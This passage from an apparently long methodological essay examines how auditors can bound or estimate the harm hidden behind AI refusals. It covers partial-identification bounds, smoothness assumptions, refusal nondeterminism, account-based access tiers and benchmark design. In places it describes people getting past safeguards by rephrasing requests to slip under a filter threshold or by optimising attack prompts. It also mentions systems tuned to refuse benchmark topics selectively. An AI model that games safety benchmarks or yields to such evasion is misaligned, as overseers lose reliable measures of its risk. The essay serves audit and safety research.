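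Uncertainty about the refusal rate widens the range further. Suppose the auditor knows that 0.1% of answers are harmful but knows only that the refusal rate is between 1% and 10%. The range then runs from 900 to 100,900 harmful requests per million.

### Assumptions that change little

Some of the 40,000 refusals may not be deterministic, and for those the auditor could assume that harm is missing at random. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, handle this kind of mixture by using the usual estimate where the data overlap and bounding only the rest. The width of the bounds then falls from the overall refusal rate times M to the share of always-declined requests times M. Suppose 10,000 of the refusals are for kinds of request that the system sometimes answers, and 1% of those answers are harmful. The estimate for these refusals is then 100 harmful cases,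 and the range becomes 1,060 to 31,060.

The log can neither confirm nor contradict that assumption. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, distinguishes assumptions about only the missing outcomes, which can never conflict with the data, from assumptions about the whole population, which sometimes can. For example, the 960 harmful answers would refute an assumption that fewer than 500 requests per million were harmful overall. Missing at random is an assumption about only the missing outcomes. There is also good reason to doubt it, because output filters read each answer and flagged users face stricter rules.

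A more believable assumption is that declined requests are, on average, at least as harmful as answered ones. Then E[H | R = 1] is at least 0.001, which raises the lower end of the original range from 960 cases to 1,000 and leaves the upper end at 40,960. This assumption can't be tested from the log either, and it could be false. A filter might catch clumsy questions from curious people while skilled attackers disguise theirs and get answers.

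The auditor can make the stronger assumption that harm never falls as the danger of a request rises. Khan and colleagues mention a medical version, in which outcomes rise or fall steadily with a patient's risk score. In the earlier regression example, the auditor scores requests from 0 to 10 and finds that 0.4% of answers are harmful at a score of 8, above which the system declines everything. If all 40,000 declined requests score above 8, at least 160 of them would have had harmful answers, and the lower end rises to 1,120. The assumption is partly testable, since the auditor can check whether harm rises with the score between 0 and 8. It doesn't lower the upper end, because that would require answered requests that score higher than the declined ones, and there are none.

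### Limiting how fast harm can rise

To bring the upper end down, the auditor has to assume something about how much worse the declined requests could be. Khan and colleagues do this by limiting how quickly the average outcome can change from one case to a similar one. Write μ(x) for the average harm of answers to requests of kind x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two kinds of request on some measure of similarity. The assumption, which mathematicians call Lipschitz smoothness, is that

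|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where L is a slope limit that the auditor chooses. If x is always declined, each answered kind x′ then puts a ceiling and a floor on its harm. Taking the lowest ceiling and the highest floor, and keeping both within the possible range, gives

max{0, highest of [μ(x′) − L · d(x, x′)]} ≤ μ(x) ≤ min{M, lowest of [μ(x′) + L · d(x, x′)]}

Suppose L is 2, and the answered request nearest to a declined one is 0.2 away and has an average harm of 0.1. The declined request's harm can be at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. The floor stays at 0 because 0.1 − 0.4 is negative. If the auditor found another answered request 0.1 away, with an average harm of 0.15, the ceiling would drop to 0.35. If a ceiling of 0.5 held for every declined request in the imaginary log, the top of the range would fall from 40,960 to 20,960.

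Khan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these limits without a further assumption. They also show that declined requests never tighten the limits on one another, because the distance from an answered request to a declined one is never shorter by way of a second declined request. An auditor who wants a narrower range should therefore look for answered requests as close as possible to the declined ones, rather than collect more refusals.

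### How smoothness bounds performed

The researchers removed some of the outcomes from real data and tested their bounds on what remained, so they could compare the results with the truth. One dataset came from an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site was choosing its featured article at random. They discarded records to imitate a site that never showed weaker articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. Then they estimated the click rate of policies that would show those articles to some of these users.

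A slope limit (L) of 1 gave an interval 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bound when 4.3% of cases had no overlap, and 73.5% narrower when 16.8% had none. With larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the full random data. A statistical model that extrapolated without bounds overestimated the click rate.

A 91.5% reduction would shrink the range in the running example from 40,000 to 3,400. But the reduction depends on L and on how close the answered cases are to the refused ones, and clicks may differ far less between similar news articles than harm does between similar chemistry questions.

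The other test used 1,299 records from a yeast dataset, each belonging to one of four classes. The task was to estimate how often one policy would choose the right class, using the log of another policy that never chose classes it considered less than 5% likely. Khan and colleagues drew repeated samples and checked whether the fitted model respected each slope limit where there were data. If the model broke a limit, that limit produced no interval, and they counted the run as a miss.

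| Slope limit L | Runs that respected the limit, 5,000 records | Runs that respected the limit, 10,000 records | Intervals containing the true value to within 0.01, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| No limit (worst-case bound) | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

The smoothness assumption is partly testable, because if harm changes faster than L among the answered requests, L is too low. The test can take a lot of data, though. An L of 2 looked acceptable in almost every sample of 5,000 records but failed in most samples of 10,000.

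No amount of data extends the test to the declined requests. Khan and colleagues point out that the outcome may be much less smooth where nobody has observed it, so the steepest slope among answered cases is only a minimum for L. How far above that minimum to set L is a judgement about the subject matter.

Choosing how to measure distance also takes judgement, and is hard for text. Kireyev represents each prompt as a list of 1,024 numbers, produced by a model that places similar texts close together. This method matched a prompt asking for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours with one asking for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The wording is nearly the same, but harm need not vary smoothly with wording. Khan and colleagues add that most points are far apart in spaces with very many dimensions, which makes the bounds loose.

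### An assumption that gives a single number

A strong enough assumption narrows the range to a single value. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) addresses systems in which eligibility rules or safety constraints rule out some actions entirely, and it uses logged information from an earlier moment. For refusals, that could be a user's previous request. People who last asked about pesticides might next ask some questions that the system answers and some that it always declines. Although there is no overlap for the declined questions themselves, there is overlap among users with that history, and the method weights the data by history.

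The method works if the error in the auditor's model of harm doesn't depend on the current request, once the history is fixed. In Tamano's experiments, it substantially reduced bias compared with standard methods, particularly as more cases lacked overlap. For refusals, however, the assumption would mean that a model trained on answered questions about garden sprays is wrong by the same amount about declined questions on nerve agents. The auditor can't check this because the log contains no answers to the declined questions. Comparing decision-makers who decline different cases, as researchers do with judges and lenders, relies on other assumptions.

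### Requests at a filter's threshold

An auditor who distrusts slope limits might assume only that harm varies continuously, with no sudden jumps. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) explains why this assumption is too weak to bound the harm. Continuity guarantees that requests near enough to each other have similar harm, but it doesn't specify how near is enough, so harm could still take any value at any fixed distance from the answered requests.

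If harm is continuous in a filter's score, an auditor can make a single estimate of harm for requests just above the cut-off, which the system always declines, without assuming a slope limit. Suppose the filter declines everything that scores above 8. Requests at 8.01 must then be about as harmful as requests at 7.99, which the auditor can observe. If 0.4% of answers are harmful just below the cut-off, about 0.4% would be harmful just above it. This estimate would help a company decide whether to move the cut-off slightly. If a new cut-off of 8.1 let through another 500 requests a month, the company could expect about two more harmful answers.

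The auditor needs the filter's own score to do this. The category and explanation that Anthropic returns with a refusal don't show how close the request came to the cut-off. A danger score devised by the auditor would not work, because the filter doesn't use it, so answered and declined requests would be mixed together along the scale.

With the real scores and the text of the requests, the auditor could at least look for problems. A cluster of strangely worded requests just below the cut-off would suggest that people were rephrasing dangerous questions until they got through. Requests just below the cut-off might then be more harmful than those just above it, which would make the estimate wrong.

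Even a correct estimate covers only the marginal requests. An auditor working at the edge of Anthropic's "safety margin" of probably benign requests would find almost no harm, but would be wrong to assume the same of requests far inside that margin.

### Asking a narrower question

Another way to avoid extrapolating is to change the quantity being estimated. *Trimming* leaves out the cases whose outcome was nearly certain and estimates an average for the rest. Kireyev uses it to study whether users continue a conversation after a refusal. Across the 13 samples with enough data for a precise estimate, trimming typically changed the estimate by about one percentage point.

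But for Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly half of the risky requests had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9. The model had answered too few comparable requests, so Kireyev left it out of the main results. Kireyev notes that the models an operator most wants to audit can have the least usable variation in their logs. An auditor of harm who trims a log by dropping requests with extreme refusal probabilities will likewise lose the weapons questions first, because the system almost always refuses them. The resulting estimate may be sound, but it is an average over only the requests that the system could plausibly have either answered or refused.

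A related approach keeps every request but asks about a smaller change in the refusal policy. The auditor estimates what would happen if the system multiplied the odds of each refusal by some factor δ. A request with refusal probability π would then have the probability

π′ = δπ / (1 − π + δπ)

If the system declines a kind of question 90% of the time, the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Cutting the odds to a third (δ = 1/3) makes them 3 to 1, a refusal probability of 75%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the system would answer 250, up from 100. If 2% of the answers are harmful, the number of harmful answers would rise from two to five. When the refusal probability π is exactly 1, the formula gives δ/δ = 1 for every positive δ, so the system would still decline the request every time, and such requests contribute no harm before or after the change. The calculation therefore requires missing at random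 but not positivity, and the auditor learns nothing from it about the requests that the system always declines.

Some comparisons have the same result whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms for decisions such as bail, where a court sees whether a defendant misbehaves only if it releases them. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the decision rates are for two groups. Without assuming anything about the unseen outcomes, they can sometimes show that the current algorithm does not make the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In those cases, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes.

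An auditor can make a simpler comparison of the same sort with refusals. If two filters always decline the same weapons questions and differ only on requests that the auditor has seen answered, the hidden harm of the weapons questions cancels out when the auditor compares the filters.

### Refusals sit where harm is likely to jump

Smoothness is a doubtful assumption here because developers try to place refusals where a small change in the request makes a large difference to the danger. For example, a question about how nerve agents affect the body shares most of its vocabulary with a question about how to make one. A developer who answers the first and always declines the second believes that harm rises steeply between them.

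If 90% of the answers to the declined request with a ceiling of 0.5 would in fact have been harmful, that ceiling is far too low. Only a slope limit of 4 or more would have included the true value, and at 4.5 the ceiling reaches 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The auditor could not detect the error from the log. As Manski observes, analysts can detect that a model fails where they have data, but its failure beyond the data is "inherently not detectable".

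Defenders of bounds can accept all of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Everyone who reports a figure for hidden harm has assumed something about it, even if the assumption is hidden too, as it is with the weighting estimate of 0.00096. Manski calls the habit of reporting exact results that depend on such assumptions "incredible certitude". His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions become stronger. Starting from the weakest assumptions gives people who disagree a range they can all accept, and shows which further assumption they disagree about.

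People can at least argue about a specific slope limit, L. A chemist who thinks L should be 4 can recompute the upper bound as 0.9. If the company later releases a few withheld answers and they are more harmful than the bound allowed, everyone can see that L was too low and raise it.

Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working out how much smoothness it needs, rather than committing to one value of L. In the Yahoo data, a site that wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% from one of the policies could count on it as long as L was no more than 0.5. A regulator could likewise ask whether the average harm of answering the declined request would stay below 0.3. If an answered neighbour 0.2 away had a harm of 0.1, the average harm would stay below 0.3 as long as L was less than 1. Specialists could then debate whether that is plausible.

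This is a good defence of stating the assumption, but it doesn't make a low slope limit more plausible for nerve agents. Smoothness is easiest to believe for the ordinary biology homework that a broad filter catches, and an auditor may be able to show that the hidden harm there is small. For the requests that the developer most wanted to stop, any slope limit high enough to be safe is likely to leave a range almost as wide as 0 to M.

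## The case that deployed refusals are not deterministic

The impossibility proof and the worst-case bounds apply to requests that a system declines every time. But a language model generates text partly at random, so it may decline a request once and answer the same request on another attempt. If most refusals vary in this way, positivity holds, and an auditor can learn what the system withheld by reading the answers it did give.

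### Why the same request can get different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. Suppose that for some request only two openings are likely, an apology and the start of an answer, and that the model favours the apology by 9 to 1. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows these odds:

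odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

At temperature 1, 90% of users get the apology. At 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and nearly 99% of users get it. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every user should get it.

In practice, results vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it rounds the 0.1 away, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which they add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities, and sometimes a different word, at busy and quiet times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number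 and version of the chips also change the responses. In reasoning models, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

Rounding has only a small effect on refusals. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 12% and 58% of responses at temperature 0 matched exactly from one run to the next, but the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Close calls are the most likely to change. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect of rounding is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows processing. In one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic processing cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

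A filter with a fixed cut-off makes no random draw, so it gives the same text the same result unless the score is close enough to the cut-off for rounding to matter. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that OpenAI's moderation filter stayed constant between published updates, while the refusal rates of all the language models changed. Its monitoring system, AI Watchman, repeatedly asked several AI systems to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 pages, answering on some dates and refusing on others. DeepSeek, a Chinese system whose refusals often arrive as error codes, declined about 2.5% of the English pages, or roughly 78, and was inconsistent on only seven.

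When a system has both a filter and a model that refuses, the filter can cancel out the model's randomness. If the filter blocks a request with probability f, and the model declines what gets through with probability m, then

π(x) = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − m)

If a model declines a request 90% of the time, an auditor can study the 10% of attempts that the model answers, unless a filter in front of it always blocks that request (f = 1).

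### How often open models change their decisions

The most detailed measurements of this variation come from small open models. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025, revised in October 2026) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model received every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once.

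| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These figures overstate how often an auditor would get an answer to read, because many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

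Some of the changes were judge errors. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses with all five seeds to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. At least nine of that model's 81 changes at temperature 0 were therefore judge errors, and the true number could be higher because this check works only when the responses are identical. For Llama, the judge's labels were inconsistent for one of 643 such prompts.

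The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. On average, 99% of the responses to a self-harm prompt had the same label. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the models' training leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Fifteen prompts is a small sample, but the pattern is a problem for an auditor, who would get many answers about song lyrics and hardly any about suicide methods.

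### Measurements on commercial systems

Larsen's models ran without filters and were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in August 2026. Jordan sent each model 7,664 prompts from public test sets. For each of the 4,518 refusals outside the most harmful group, Jordan sent the prompt four more times. Only 399 of these cases, or 9%, produced a mixture of refusals and other replies.

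Four repeats will miss a lot of variation. A model that answers a prompt 10% of the time has a 66% chance of giving no answer in four attempts. Errors by the AI judges can instead overstate variation, since a mislabelled reply can make a constant refusal look mixed. The bigger limitation here is that Jordan did not repeat the 601 prompts in the most harmful group, which an auditor of hidden harm would most want to know about.

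Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, gave commercial models the same prompt, which asked them to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 attempts in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 the following February, even at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts through its website but in none of 20 through the API, where it rated the claim 25 every time.

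The two interfaces may use different instructions and safety layers, so an auditor who treats that 25 as the answer the website withheld may be wrong. When a model answered through both, the ratings sometimes differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the programming interface and 36 on the web.

Overall refusal rates are much steadier than individual decisions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected responses from 13 models twice and found nearly the same refusal patterns on the 138 queries common to both rounds (correlation 0.975). This is consistent with the flips on single prompts, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out, as they very nearly did in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. A company can therefore report a stable refusal rate while individual users get different results from the same request.

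### Chance refusals as a natural experiment

Kireyev uses this variation in a method called RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), which measures whether users give up after a refusal. RAW searches existing chat logs for cases where the same model declined one request and answered a nearly identical one. A company could also measure the same effect by randomising refusals.

For each conversation, an AI judge records whether the model's first reply was a refusal. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message. To compare conversations with similar opening messages, Kireyev describes each opening message by its text embedding (the 1,024 numbers mentioned earlier) and a score from a moderation tool.

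The simplest comparison matches each declined message with an answered one that has similar content and a similar risk score. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech. The model declined one and answered the other, and only the user who got an answer wrote back. Such pairs are convincing but scarce. Strict matching produced 61 pairs from the 537 risky messages that Vicuna declined.

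To use the rest of the log, Kireyev turns to a doubly robust estimator. It resembles the one for E[H] but estimates the effect of refusal only on the conversations that the model declined. Let Y be 1 if the user continues and 0 otherwise, let m̂₀(x) be the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, and let p be the share of conversations declined. Then

effect = average of [ (Rᵢ − (1 − Rᵢ) × π̂(Xᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ))) × (Yᵢ − m̂₀(Xᵢ)) / p ]

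One prompt in the GPT-4 Turbo log asks for an episode of a children's series in which a character hypnotises her cousin. It appears in ten conversations, and the model declined it in nine. In one of those nine, the user stopped. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29.3%, so with p = 0.1632 this conversation contributes −0.293/0.1632, or about −1.80. The user who got an answer also stopped, despite a predicted 37.1% chance of continuing. This suggests the predictions are too high, so the answered conversation contributes a correction of +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, so a refusal made users about 13 percentage points less likely to continue.

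The fitted probabilities can be rough. In the same example, the estimated chance of refusal for the declined conversation was 56%, although the model had declined that exact prompt nine times in ten.

Kireyev then checks for overlap. A result enters the main analysis only if the log has at least 500 refusals, the weighting does not depend on a handful of conversations, and the 95% confidence interval is at most 12 points wide. The method also limits every estimated refusal probability to between 0.02 and 0.98. This stops a few conversations from dominating the average, but the formula then still returns a number when the true probability is 1. An auditor using this method would need to look separately for prompts that never got an answer.

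Finally, Kireyev calculates how strong a hidden cause of refusal would have to be to overturn each result. The model might, for example, respond to some feature of a user's style that the embedding misses, and users with that style might be more likely to leave anyway. For 6 of the 13 main results, such a factor would have to make the odds of refusal in one of two matched conversations more than three times the odds in the other.

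Those 13 results come from 19 combinations of model and chat collection, covering 15 models. In seven, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o up to 17.4 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for message content changed some models' estimates substantially. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points, because people who send risky messages tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get.

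### Using the method to estimate harm

Kireyev measures whether users continue, not whether anyone comes to harm. But the same design could be used for harm, and in one way the task would be easier. The effect of a refusal on users depends on what happens both with and without it, whereas the harm of declined requests concerns only what would happen if the system answered. The auditor would grade the answered requests and average over the declined ones:

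E[H | R = 1] = E[μ₀(X) | R = 1]

When the random draw of the first few words determines whether the model refuses, the refusal is unrelated to what the answer would have contained or what the user would have done with it. Harm is then missing at random because of how the software works, so the auditor doesn't have to defend a slope limit or a danger score. The argument fails if the model starts to answer and breaks off when the content becomes dangerous, or if an output filter removes the worst answers.

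Even then, the auditor could not tell from the estimate how much harm chance refusals prevent, because users can ask again. If a later attempt succeeds, the refusal has only delayed the answer. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

### Changes over time and in how users ask

Companies also change their models and policies, so a system may decline a request it previously answered. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found several unannounced changes. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

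AI Watchman normally sends each page once per round, so some apparent changes could be due to chance. To check, the researchers sent a few pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model declined "History of abortion" every time and never declined "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It declined "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not declined that page in any earlier round. At that rate, the model would accept the page in about one round in four, so a single response is weak evidence of the policy. The researchers concluded that refusals of abortion-related pages had probably increased, but they could not establish why.

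An auditor could use the August answers to judge what the September refusals withheld. For hazard, this works if the update changed only which requests the model refuses, but it may have changed the answers too. Scarso and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Chat, the successor to GPT-5.1 Chat, never refused their prompt but gave the claim an average rating of 24.5, compared with about 17 from the older model when it answered. For counterfactual harm, the comparison also requires that the timing of the change be unrelated to who is asking, and a policy change may coincide with a news event that brings in different users.

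Users are another source of variation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* gives an example in which a website always lists three products in the same order, and visitors click them 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. A new policy would vary the order and raise clicks on the third product to 48%. The paper's method therefore counts each past sale of that product 0.48/0.2 = 2.4 times. It requires every product to have some chance of being clicked under the old policy, and it assumes that what people buy after clicking does not depend on the rest of the list.

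People who want the same thing ask for it in different ways, and a chatbot may answer some versions and decline others. An auditor could group requests by what the user wants and give more weight to the answered versions. This assumes that the harm of an answer depends on what the user wants and not on how they asked, which is doubtful, since a system may answer one version because it asks for less dangerous detail. If the system declines every version, the group has no answers to weight.

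### Firm refusals leave little to compare

At any temperature above 0, a language model gives every token some probability, so in theory its own refusals are never deterministic, although some systems set the probability of the least likely tokens to 0 before sampling. But a tiny probability is of no practical use to an auditor. Suppose a system answers a certain kind of weapons question once in a million times and receives 1,000 such questions a year. An auditor would wait 1,000 years, on average, for one answer, and inverse probability weighting would count that answer a million times.

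The evidence suggests that refusals vary least when they are firmest. In Larsen's study, none of the 20 attempts produced full compliance in 87% of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Within each model, the prompts it answered more often were less stable, and prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others. Rounding adds little variation to firm refusals, since it barely affects probabilities near 1. Kireyev left Llama-2-13b-chat out of the main results because its refusals were firm.

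If Jordan's figure of 9% held for the imaginary system, about 3,600 of its 40,000 refusals would be random, and the auditor could estimate the harm behind them. Suppose 36 of those requests, or 1%, would have received harmful answers. The other 36,400 refusals would still need a worst-case bound, so the range for all million requests would be 996 to 37,396 harmful answers, instead of 960 to 40,960. The range would probably narrow less than this, because Jordan's figure leaves out the most harmful prompts.

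### When a fixed rule looks random

Some refusals that vary in the log are not random. A system may apply a fixed rule based on account data that the auditor cannot see. GPT-6 Astra, for example, treats flagged users more strictly.

According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, approved customers get "reduced refusals" on certain models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the customer needs approval for Daybreak Red, the higher of two access tiers, and must also have Daybreak switched on for the request. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same model and get different results because their access differs.

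An account's history can also affect how the system handles a request. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent GPT-5.3-Codex traffic that it judged high-risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. It used account-level checks and planned to replace most of them with checks on individual requests. Under account-level checks, an auditor who sends hundreds of suspicious prompts may change how the system treats the next one, so the attempts can't be treated as independent.

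Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a software flaw. The system answers the 100 with approved accounts and always declines the other 900. One of the 100 misuses the answer. An auditor without the account data sees a 90% refusal rate and concludes that positivity holds. Inverse probability weighting then counts the one harmful case ten times, which gives an estimate of 10 harmful cases if the system answered everyone. But a company that reviews applicants' identity and intended use, as OpenAI does for Daybreak, would expect the users it approves to be safer than the rest. If 10% of the 900 would have misused the answer, the true total is 91.

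Kireyev's kind of sensitivity analysis would not fix this estimate. It models the effect of a hidden factor that multiplies the odds of refusal by, say, 3, but approval takes the probability of refusal from 1 to 0, which no finite multiple can represent.

Seeing the account data would correct the mistake but would not improve the estimate. The system never declines approved users and always declines the rest, so harm is missing at random within each group, but positivity fails for the unapproved users. The harm their requests would have caused if answered is therefore unidentifiable again. Hazard is easier to estimate because the answers given to approved users show what the same model would have written for everyone else.

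An auditor without the account data can still test for a rule that depends on it by sending the same request repeatedly from several accounts. Mixed results within one account suggest randomness, provided the account's status has not changed. Results that are constant within each account but differ between accounts suggest a fixed rule. Jordan's repeated prompts and Larsen's seeds are tests repeated within one account, and they show that some refusals are random, but they cannot show how the system treats accounts unlike the tester's own.

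## The case that an audit does not need this quantity

The impossibility proof, the bounds and the use of chance refusals all assume that an auditor wants to know what the declined requests would have led to. Another auditor might say an audit doesn't need this, because a declined request produces no answer and so can't do harm through one. Similarly, a pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription harms nobody with the pills, whatever they would have done. On this view, the harm of the deployed system comes from its answers, which reviewers can read.

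In the notation used so far, that harm is

deployed harm = P(R = 0) · E[H | R = 0]

which is the first half of the identity for E[H]. For the imaginary system it is 0.00096, or 960 harmful answers per million requests. As an estimate of E[H], that number was right only if every withheld answer was harmless. As a measure of deployed harm it is simply correct. It requires neither missing at random nor positivity.

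This argument is reconstructed from how auditors and benchmark designers treat refusals. No one is known to have defended it in print. They commonly count a refusal as a safe outcome. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) put risky instructions to 22 models and counted a higher refusal rate as better alignment with safety guidelines. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports a "non-harmful rate" that combines refusals with answers given the lowest risk rating. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because it refused.

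The most developed example is a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and a group of AI models labels each response as violating the standard or not. Human annotators are told to judge the responses, not the prompts. A plain refusal contains nothing that could violate the standard, so it passes.

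The resulting grade still does not measure deployed harm. Contractors write the prompts, so the mix differs from what the public sends, and Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. They also forbid developers to study the listed topics and tune a system to refuse them selectively. A system tuned that way could earn a top grade without improving its answers to dangerous requests that were not tested.

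### Which audit question needs which quantity

An audit does not need this quantity to measure how much harm the system's answers do under the present refusal policy and with the present users, but auditors ask other questions too. The last column of the table assumes that refusals are deterministic and that the auditor has a complete log of live traffic with every answer graded.

| Audit question | Quantity needed | Can the auditor get it? |
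|---|---|---|
| How much harm do the system's answers do now? | Deployed harm | Yes |
| How much harm would follow if the safeguards failed or the company removed them? | E[H] | No |
| Would the withheld answers be good enough to use as a backup? | Quality of the withheld answers | No |
| Do the refusals prevent more harm than they cause? | E[H given R = 1] and the harm of refusing | No |
| Does the system decline some groups' requests, or requests about them, more often? | Refusal rate for each group | Yes, if the log identifies the groups |
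| Would the withheld answers treat groups unequally? | Withheld answers, compared by group | No |

### If the safeguard fails or the company lifts it

Deployed harm describes a system whose refusals work. Suppose a fault lets through a random 1% of the requests that the imaginary system would have declined, which is 400 of the 40,000. Harmful answers then rise from 960 to 980 per million requests if 5% of the withheld answers are harmful, and to 1,160 if 50% are. An auditor who knows only the deployed harm can't tell these cases apart before the fault happens.

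Deliberate attacks are worse than random faults, because the people who get through are not a random sample of those refused. Ghosh and colleagues concede that an expert attacker adapting to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers than they measured with their benchmark. In a preliminary study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation.

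A defender of the irrelevance view can fairly reply that a successful attack produces an answer, which appears in the log and is therefore already included in deployed harm. This is true of past attacks that reviewers have found, but it doesn't show how bad the next one could be, and some failures leave no log at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should not stop at a company's public products, because harm can also come from theft of a model or from its use inside the company. A thief can run the model on other machines without the company's filters.

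Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. An auditor who did this could accurately report 960 harmful answers per million requests "under the current refusal policy". But companies change these policies often. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's broad biology filter with a narrower one, an auditor could have used tests with the safeguards off, but not the deployed harm under the old filter, to predict what the new one would let through.

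### If someone may use the withheld answer

Choe and colleagues give two examples in which a withheld output can still matter to safety. A classifier in a partly self-driving car may abstain and hand control back to the driver. If the driver isn't paying attention, the car still needs a safe decision from the system. Similarly, a hospital may use software that reads scans and passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. The radiologist will be unable to resolve some of these cases too, so the hospital sometimes has to fall back on the software's withheld prediction.

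When a chatbot instead reroutes a declined request to a second model, the user receives that model's answer, so deployed harm includes any harm from it. But to find out whether rerouting made things better, an auditor would have to compare that answer with the one the first model would have given. Choe and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for classifiers that defer to a human expert. It is the expert's score on each deferred case minus the score the classifier would have earned.

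### If the audit asks whether refusing is worth it

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, study the trade-off between mistakes and refusals for classifiers that may reject a case. A wrong classification costs 1, a rejection costs ρ (between 0 and 1), and a correct classification costs nothing. It follows that rejecting a set of cases pays off if the classifier would have been wrong on more than a share ρ of them. For an AI system's refusals, with each harmful answer scored as 1, the condition becomes

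E[H | R = 1] > ρ

If a refusal does a hundredth as much harm as a harmful answer, the imaginary system's refusals prevent more harm than they cause when more than 400 of the 40,000 withheld answers would have been harmful. The log is consistent with any number from 0 to 40,000, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the number exceeds 400.

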